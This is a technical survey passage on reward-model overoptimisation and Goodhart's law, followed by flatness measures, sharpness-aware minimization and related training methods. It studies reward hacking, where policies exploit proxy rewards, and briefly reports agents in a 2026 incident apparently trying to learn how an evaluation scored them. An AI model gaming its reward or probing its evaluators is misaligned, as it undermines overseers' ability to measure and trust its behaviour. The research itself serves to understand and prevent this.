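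Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality is unbounded, the expected quality of the optimal policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that would raise the average score substantially with little KL divergence. Using its best find 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and future reward sources may have heavier tails.

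A proxy can fail even when its error has light tails, if the error depends on quality. In an example adapted from theirs, quality is standard normal. The error is zero for answers with quality above 1 or below −1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre answers in between. At high thresholds, mediocre answers with large positive errors far outnumber excellent ones, so the average quality of the top-scoring answers cannot rise above 1.

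Designers can avoid the heavy-tail problem by bounding the reward, but a bounded reward can assign the same value to very different outcomes. For example, a stock-trading system whose reward is clipped may get the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one, so the reward gives it no incentive to choose the smaller loss.

### Overoptimisation in reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-era models to make the first careful measurements of how real reward models fail when a policy is optimised harder against them. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

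As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score's gain over the original policy fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and on the method of optimisation. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so spending four times the best KL budget wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$.

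Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

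Independent normal noise cannot produce a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy breaks down outside its usual range. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are dependent, because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make answers worse. The two explanations are compatible.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies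 softer versions of best-of-$n$ and shows that, in a toy problem with a known true reward, they can be tuned to stop exactly where that reward peaks. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward errors can also slow training, because the policy can stall near a bad answer with a mediocre proxy score before reaching a better one.

The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law for the best achievable gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$:

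$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Experiments testing how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

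In their theory, the true reward levels off with extra optimisation but does not decline, because the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, and maximising such an unbiased estimate cannot do harm on average. A falling gold score means that the reward model's estimates for the answers the optimiser finds are higher than its data justify. In the power-law example, an estimator that accounted for the error distribution would rank an answer with a moderate score above one with an enormous score.

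How bad the outcome can get is less certain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, establish conditions under which a capable enough system pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any degree of misspecification, however small, a catastrophic proxy exists. The proxy constructed in the proof is unnatural, and the proof does not show how likely training is to arrive at it.

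### How optimisation shifts its own data

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. With stronger selection, fewer of those answers score as high as a typical winner, so there is less data to correct the proxy where its accuracy matters most. For example, a typical best-of-100 winner is in the top 1% by proxy score, and about ten of 1,000 training answers fall in that range. A typical best-of-60,000 winner is in the top 60,000th, and the chance that any of the 1,000 answers falls in that range is about one in sixty.

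Reinforcement learning can move further from the original policy than best-of-$n$, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. Their formula assumes that the curve keeps its shape in every round, which they had not tested. Retraining also does not reduce the part of the error that comes from noise.

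Deploying a system can also shift the data. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a recommender system whose users come to like whatever they have been watching. A pre-deployment test underestimates this effect, but its scores still correlate with real performance at 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate systems, the one with the best test score got 61,099 on the test and a real score of 986. Another candidate would have achieved a real score of 56,539.

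Capable agents may also try to find out how the proxy works. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a July security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation scored them.

### Correlated proxies

A definition of reward hacking has to distinguish a good proxy that fails when optimised from a measure that was never any good. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. A proxy reward must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

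In one traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but self-driving cars that maximise it learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway speeds up, while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a leftover error with variance $1-r^2$. Moving to a new policy can raise the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is a measure of the distance between the two policies. If $\Delta$ stands for the change in a rescaled reward relative to the base policy, it follows that

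$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ instead of the KL divergence. The two penalties differ greatly for rare events. Raising a probability from $q$ to a much larger $\alpha$ adds about $\alpha^2/q$ to $\chi^2$, so the policy that evaded the KL penalty with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a $\chi^2$ of about a million.

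The guarantee is conservative. In the normal best-of-$n$ example, where $r=1/\sqrt2$, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.32 when $n=4$, while the actual gain there is 0.73. Beyond $n=12$ there is no guaranteed gain, although true quality keeps rising.

Their second recommendation is to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Comparing only their choices within each situation can miss how small differences add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

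The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in four of their environments. "KL on actions" is the usual penalty, and "χ² on visits" is the recommended one.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
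| Proxy, χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Either penalty prevents the collapse. The recommended one makes a large difference for glucose control, but its effect for the chatbot is small and within the variation between runs. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength required the true reward, which designers don't have. The formula for the ideal strength doesn't solve this, because it depends on the unknown correlation $r$.

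### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while its performance on new ones stalls or gets worse. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argues that this is an instance of Goodhart's law, with the training loss as the proxy and performance on new data as the goal. In the worst case, which Sohl-Dickstein calls the strong version of the law, efficient optimisation of the proxy leaves performance on the goal worse than before. If the analogy holds, the standard remedies for overfitting might work on other proxies, including stopping early, penalising unusual solutions, adding noise, and making the model either much smaller or much larger.

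The analogy fits the target-plus-error model exactly, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang also observe. But a training loss contains two errors. Let $\hat{\mathcal E}(\theta)$ be the average loss on $N$ training examples, $\mathcal E(\theta)$ its expected value over the whole distribution, and $\mathcal T(\theta)$ the loss that would express what the designers want. Then

$$\hat{\mathcal E}(\theta)=\mathcal T(\theta)+\underbrace{\big[\hat{\mathcal E}(\theta)-\mathcal E(\theta)\big]}_{\text{finite sample}}+\underbrace{\big[\mathcal E(\theta)-\mathcal T(\theta)\big]}_{\text{misspecification}}$$

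Overfitting comes from the finite-sample term. For any fixed $\theta$, this term typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. The misspecification term doesn't contain $N$, so more labels from doctors who misread a rare tumour would not reduce it.

Reward-model overoptimisation involves both finite-sample error and a gap between what people choose and what they want. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one, as we would expect from a finite-sample error. Their setup could not reveal the gap between choices and wants, because the gold model was the target by definition. With human labels, some of this gap would remain however many labels there were.

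Designers can also detect overfitting more easily than a misspecified objective. Held-out examples from the same source show when overfitting begins, so early stopping works well against it. But if the held-out labels contain the same systematic mistake as the training labels, testing on them won't reveal it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance how far a misspecified objective can be optimised before it fails, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. Their premise is too strong where designers can check a sample of outputs against a better measure of the target, as they could with the gold model, but designers often lack such a measure.

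A remedy for finite-sample error therefore may not work on misspecification. Penalties for leaving familiar territory work on both, provided that the proxy is sound in that territory. Early stopping needs an independent measure of the target. Making the model larger often reduces overfitting, but under Marklund and colleagues' conditions greater capability makes a misspecified objective dangerous. The case for regularisers that favour flat minima is clearest for finite-sample error, because they discourage solutions that depend on fine details of the parameters. They can help against misspecification only if the places where the proxy goes wrong also tend to be sharp, and recent attempts to prevent reward hacking with gradient regularisation rely on this being true.

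## How is flatness measured, and how do training methods seek it?

Whether a proxy's faults tend to lie at sharp minima depends partly on the definition of sharpness. Researchers use several definitions, and some give very different values for two sets of parameters that compute the same function.

### The common measures

The Hessian $H$ of the training loss $L(\theta)$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters $\theta$. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so moving a small distance $\rho$ in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda\rho^2$. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The trace of $H$ is the sum of all these curvatures.

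Two other measures compare the loss at a point with the loss around it. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a radius $\rho$, and average-case sharpness is the expected rise under random noise:

$$S_{\max}(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta),\qquad S_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\delta)\big]-L(\theta)$$

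For a small radius, these come back to the Hessian. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, derive general versions of the formulas, which at an ordinary minimum reduce to

$$S_{\max}\approx\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max},\qquad S_{\text{avg}}\approx\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness is about $\rho\|\nabla L\|$, so it measures slope during most of training and curvature only at the end. The two definitions also use $\rho$ for different distances. In a network with ten million parameters, adding noise with standard deviation $\rho$ to each parameter moves the parameter vector a distance of about $3{,}000\rho$.

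The Hessian $H$ of a network with $10^7$ parameters has $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store. Researchers instead estimate its trace and largest eigenvalue from products of $H$ with chosen vectors, which they can compute without forming the full matrix. Measuring worst-case sharpness requires searching for the nearby point with the highest loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 20 steps of gradient ascent are typically enough for this search.

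### The rescaling problem

Consider a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so that $f(x)=abx$. It has one training example, with input 1 and label 1, and its loss is

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$$

Every point on the curve $ab=1$ is a minimum, and at every one of them the network computes $f(x)=x$. The Hessian there is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and $a^2+b^2$ across it. The trace is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$. By this measure the second minimum is about fifty times as sharp as the first, but the two networks give the same output for every input, so they do equally well on any data, shifted or not.

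Many deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* uses this to show that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

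Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the error stays roughly constant. This definition fails in the opposite way, because in a ReLU network that region has infinite volume around every minimum, so all minima count as equally flat. In the toy loss, too, the strip around $ab=1$ where the loss stays below some small value has infinite area, even though it gets thinner as $a$ grows.

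### Measures that survive rescaling

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proposed adaptive sharpness, which measures each parameter's movement relative to the parameter's size. In place of $\|\delta\|\le\rho$, the limit on the movement becomes

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{|\theta_i|}\right)^2}\le\rho$$

A change of 0.1 in $b$ is then small when $b=1$ and large when $b=0.1$. Adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, its rank correlation with the gap between training and test performance was 0.64, compared with 0.17 for ordinary worst-case sharpness.

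Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights drives it towards zero without changing any predicted labels. A known fix is to divide the network's raw outputs by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from one layer of the network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that enter the layer and $w$ its weight matrix. Then for any matrix $A$,

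$$w\big(\phi(x)+A\phi(x)\big)=(w+wA)\,\phi(x)$$

so changing the features in proportion to their size has the same effect as changing the weights in proportion to theirs. Their measure, Relative Flatness, weights the curvature by the size of the weights accordingly:

$$\kappa(w)=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here $w_s$ is a row of $w$, and $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of second derivatives for rows $s$ and $s'$. A high value means a sharp minimum, despite the name. For a linear model with squared error, $\kappa$ is a constant times $\|w\|^2$, the ridge regression penalty.

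Relative Flatness does not change when a whole layer is rescaled. It also does not change when a single neuron is rescaled, unless that neuron feeds the layer chosen for the measurement. Standardising those neurons by how much their outputs vary over the training set removes this exception. *FAM* (2023) uses the measure as a penalty during training.

The link between $\kappa$ and performance on new data depends on the assumption that a small change in the features does not change the correct label. When Petzka and colleagues generated data that violated this assumption, the correlation between Relative Flatness and the generalisation gap disappeared.

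The Fisher–Rao norm has the broadest invariance of the three. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define it by

$$\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{fr}}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell)^2\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. For ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer), Liang and colleagues proved that it depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs. Any two settings of such a network that compute the same function therefore have the same norm, whether or not a rescaling connects them. If the labels follow the model's own predicted distribution, the squared norm equals the average of $\theta^{\top}H\theta$. This is curvature in a single direction, the one in which all weights grow by the same percentage.

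The table gives these measures for the two equivalent minima, with $\rho=0.1$ where a radius is needed. The Fisher–Rao row assumes labels drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around the network's output.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.010 | 0.50 |
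| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative Flatness of the second layer | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared | 4 | 4 |

Invariance to rescaling does not guarantee that a measure predicts generalisation well. Petzka and colleagues computed five measures at 110 minima of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Relative Flatness correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap. The Fisher–Rao norm, though invariant, correlated most weakly, below even the ordinary Hessian trace, which rescaling can change arbitrarily.

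### Sharpness-aware minimization

The best-known method for seeking flat minima is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced at Google. It replaces the training loss with the worst loss within a radius $\rho$, plus the usual penalty on large weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)$$

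Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g=\nabla L(\theta)$ on a batch of examples.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $\theta'=\theta+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient $g'=\nabla L(\theta')$ on the same batch.
4. Return to $\theta$ and descend with the second gradient: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,g'$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

This procedure treats the loss as linear within the radius, so the worst point lies in the direction of the gradient. It also ignores how $\theta'$ changes with $\theta$, which drops a term containing second derivatives. When Foret and colleagues restored this term, they were surprised to find that the results got worse.

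SAM needs two gradients per step, so it takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. For a fair comparison, Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs go through the data twice as many times. They found that a radius of 0.05 was a good default.

Suppose that training on the toy loss has reached $(10,\,0.11)$, just off the curve $ab=1$. The ordinary gradient there is $(0.011,\,1.0)$. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM first steps to about $(10.001,\,0.210)$ and uses the gradient at that point, $(0.231,\,11.0)$. The $b$ component is 11 times as large as before, and the $a$ component is 21 times as large. With a small learning rate, repeated updates move $b$ back and forth across the curve while $a$ slowly shrinks, so the parameters drift towards the flattest minimum, $(1,1)$. Ordinary gradient descent would have stopped near $(10,\,0.1)$.

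All that drift leaves the function almost unchanged, because every point on the curve computes the same one. Plain SAM can therefore lower its objective without improving the model. ASAM, the training method that Kwon and colleagues built on adaptive sharpness, avoids this because its objective is constant along the curve. It takes a larger uphill step in larger parameters, replacing the movement $\rho\,g/\|g\|$ with

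$$\rho\,\frac{T^2g}{\|Tg\|},\qquad T=\mathrm{diag}(|\theta_1|,|\theta_2|,\dots)$$

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes the same dependence on scale and the same repair.

Other variants need less computation. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compares eight versions. LookSAM computes the second gradient only every few steps and reuses part of it in between. If it computes that gradient every fifth step, it averages 1.2 gradients per step. K-SAM computes both gradients using only the examples with the highest loss. NoSAM moves only the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

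### Penalising the gradient

Gradient-norm regularisation adds the length of the gradient to the loss:

$$L(\theta)+\mu\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$$

The penalty is zero at every minimum, so at those points it does not distinguish sharp minima from flat ones. It works because training is rarely exactly at a minimum. In the toy problem, a displacement of 0.01 across the valley produces a gradient of length 0.02 near $(1,1)$ and about 1.0 near $(10,\,0.1)$. Noise in training therefore produces a much larger penalty in the sharp part of the valley.

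Minimising the penalty requires its own gradient, which is $\mu Hg/\|g\|$. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoid computing $H$ with a finite difference. They take a second gradient a small distance $r$ uphill and see how much it has changed:

$$H\frac{g}{\|g\|}\approx\frac{\nabla L\!\left(\theta+r\,g/\|g\|\right)-\nabla L(\theta)}{r}$$

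Writing $g'$ for the uphill gradient, the full update direction becomes a mixture of the two:

$$\left(1-\frac{\mu}{r}\right)g+\frac{\mu}{r}\,g'$$

If $\mu=r$, the first term vanishes and the result is exactly SAM's update. SAM is thus a gradient penalty whose strength equals its radius. Zhao and colleagues tune $\mu$ and $r$ separately, and report that $\mu=r$ is usually not the best setting. The distance $r$ must be small enough for the approximation to hold but large enough for the two gradients to differ by more than rounding error.

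The finite difference seems to lose little accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reached 94.20% validation accuracy with finite differences after 3 hours 14 minutes of training, and 94.34% with exact derivatives after 8 hours 40 minutes. The second gradient still doubles the computation of ordinary training, so *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) applies the penalty to only a few layers, selected during training.

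### Averaging the weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, never estimates sharpness at all. Late in training, the learning rate stays high enough for the parameters to keep moving around the basin instead of settling. The method saves a copy at regular intervals, typically once per pass through the data, and returns the mean of $K$ copies:

$$\bar\theta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

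If copies of the model are scattered around the sides of a basin, their average lies nearer the middle, where the loss is lower and the surroundings are usually flatter. Each step needs only one gradient, and a running average needs memory for only one extra copy of the model.

SWAD, a version of stochastic weight averaging that Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021 for domain generalization, averages the parameters from every training step instead of one set per pass through the data. It uses the loss on held-out data to choose when to start and stop averaging, which excludes the early steps and the late ones where the model has begun to overfit.

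Averaging works only if the copies lie in a roughly bowl-shaped region. In the toy problem, $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,2)$ both have zero loss, but their mean $(1.25,\,1.25)$ has a loss of 0.16 because the valley between them is curved. SWA and SWAD therefore average copies from a single training run rather than from unrelated runs.

### What ordinary training already does

Gradient descent favours flat minima to some extent without any of these methods. Near a minimum, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the parameters move away from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on $\lambda$ is 20. In the toy problem, training can then settle only where $a^2+b^2$ is below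 20, so $a$ must lie between about 0.22 and 4.47, which rules out the minimum at $(10,\,0.1)$.

Deep networks show a related effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite several studies of full-batch gradient descent in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian becomes inversely proportional to the learning rate. They also cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent acts as if it had a gradient penalty, and that adding noise to the labels makes it reduce the Hessian trace. Consistent with this, Keskar and colleagues found that training with small batches ends at flatter minima than training with large ones.

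The learning-rate limit also makes the rescaling problem less serious. Rescaling can give any network an arbitrarily large Hessian eigenvalue, but training with a given learning rate will not normally stop at such parameters. The Hessian may therefore still be useful for comparing networks trained by the same procedure. Comparing networks trained with different learning rates is riskier, since the learning rate affects sharpness directly and may affect accuracy for other reasons.

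### What SAM's update does in practice

SAM descends from one point using a gradient computed at another, and its name does not settle what this achieves. For a small radius, the second gradient is approximately

$$g'\approx g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}$$

Multiplying by $H$ magnifies the parts of the gradient that lie along sharply curved directions. For example, if two directions have curvatures 100 and 1 and the gradient is $(1,1)$, then with $\rho=0.05$ SAM's gradient is about $(4.5,\,1.04)$, so the step is mostly along the sharper direction.

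Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain geometrically why this helps. They plotted the loss around the current parameters during training and found that SAM's gradient generally points closer to the highest nearby loss than the ordinary gradient does, so stepping the opposite way moves more directly away from that point. They also proved that if the loss has positive curvature in every direction and the two gradients aren't parallel, then at a large enough distance the loss is higher along SAM's gradient than along the ordinary one.

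The same analysis shows that the approximation is rough, because some other mixture of $g$ and $g'$ always points to a still higher loss. In the plots, the accuracy of SAM's direction varied widely over training. Taking several uphill steps should find a point with higher loss, but it can make the update less accurate. The uphill path curves, so a gradient from its far end may point in an unhelpful direction when SAM applies it at the start. This may explain why multi-step versions of SAM have performed worse than hoped. Chen and Zhou test the loss in several directions within a plane and use the one in which it is highest. The best direction changes slowly, so they seldom need to run the search. Training a standard image network on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours with their method and 2.40 with SAM.

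SAM's uphill step follows the gradient, which need not be the sharpest direction. Even so, *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that full-batch SAM, with suitably small settings, lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the curvature it was meant to reduce, as it moves along a valley of minima. The back-and-forth movement in the toy example is an instance of this.

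With a fixed radius $\rho$, SAM may never fully converge. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) shows that convergence is guaranteed only until the gradient's length falls to $\rho$ times a bound on the loss's curvature. A smaller radius lowers this threshold but weakens the preference for flat minima.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, put a number on that preference in August. They asked which minima are linearly stable, meaning that SAM started close to one does not see its expected loss blow up. With batch size $b$ and a bound $\Gamma$ on the average length of the gradient, every such minimum satisfies

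$$\lambda_{\max}\le\sqrt[3]{\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\eta^2}}$$

Smaller batches, higher learning rates and larger radii all lower the cap. The radius has a weak effect, since $\rho$ must grow eightfold to halve the cap. The proof assumes squared error, a model that fits its training data perfectly, and a region small enough for the model to be nearly linear in its parameters.

To test the prediction, Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. In all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, the largest eigenvalue tended to fall as the radius grew, and the correlation was statistically significant in 49. In a separate comparison, the largest eigenvalue was 290.5 after ordinary training and 166.6 after SAM.

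Since the theory holds only close to a minimum, they recommend the largest radius at which the linear approximation predicts the rise in loss well. Their method adjusts the radius during training to keep it at that limit. In one run, the radius began at 0.1 and often reached 0.3 near the end, and the method lowered the largest eigenvalue further, to 150.8. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) also varies the radius, on the grounds that a fixed one can be too small to escape a sharp region and needlessly large in a flat one.

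Another of Deng and Pang's results fits less well with the idea that flatter minima are better. With all settings pooled, test accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with $\sqrt[3]{b/(2\rho\eta^2)}$, the part of the cap that the designer controls, so accuracy was higher where the settings allowed sharper minima. The most likely explanation is that some radii and learning rates in the grid were too large for good training, since accuracy fell in some settings when the radius became very large. The pooled figures are not enough to separate that damage from any benefit of flatness, but they show that a setting can make minima flatter while making the model worse.

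## Why might a flat minimum survive a change in the data?

Flatness describes how the training loss responds when the parameters change, but under distribution shift the parameters stay fixed and the data change. Theorists have tried to connect flatness to robustness under shift in two main ways. One is the duality argument, which holds that a change to the inputs has the same effect on the outputs as some change to the parameters, so a model that tolerates changed parameters should also tolerate changed inputs. The other is to prove an upper bound on the error on new data, with flatness as one of its terms.

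### Turning an input change into a parameter change

The duality argument is simplest for a linear model, whose output is $w\cdot x$. Suppose the input changes from $x$ to $x+\delta$. We want a change $\Delta$ to the weights that has the same effect on the original input:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=(w+\Delta)\cdot x$$

This requires $\Delta\cdot x=w\cdot\delta$, and the shortest solution is

$$\Delta=\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,x}{\|x\|^2}$$

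The weight change that has the same effect as the input change $\delta$ has length at most $\|w\|\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. With $\|w\|=5$, $\|x\|=10$ and $\|\delta\|=1$, this bound is 0.5. So if the loss on this example stays low for every weight change of length up to 0.5, it also stays low for every input change of length up to 1, provided the correct label stays the same.

The same algebra works for a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, and *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* relies on this structure. Adding $(W\delta)x^{\top}/\|x\|^2$ to $W$ has exactly the same effect as adding $\delta$ to $x$, however large $\delta$ is and whatever the later layers do. Convolutional layers apply the same few weights at every position in an image, so changing those weights generally can't reproduce the effect of an arbitrary $\delta$.

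Yoo and Yoon state the argument for all the parameters at once. Let $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ be the matrices of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs and its parameters. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. Write $\sigma^x_{\max}$ for the largest singular value of $J_x$ and $\sigma^\theta_{\min}$ for the smallest of $J_\theta$. The theorem says that for every training input and every input change of length up to $\gamma$, some parameter change $\Delta$ has the same effect on the output and satisfies

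$$\|\Delta\|\;\le\;\max_{x}\left(\frac{\sigma^x_{\max}}{\sigma^\theta_{\min}}\right)\gamma$$

For the linear model, the two singular values are $\|w\|=5$ and $\|x\|=10$, so the formula gives 0.5 again.

The proof replaces the network with a linear approximation and solves $J_\theta\Delta=J_x\delta$. Yoo and Yoon justify the approximation partly by citing results on networks that behave almost linearly during training, but those results concern linearity in the parameters, not in the inputs. The proof also needs $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ to have full rank, which Yoo and Yoon infer from Sard's theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee full rank, since it also holds for constant functions, whose derivatives are all zero. The result is therefore safest to apply to small changes, in networks where both matrices have full rank.

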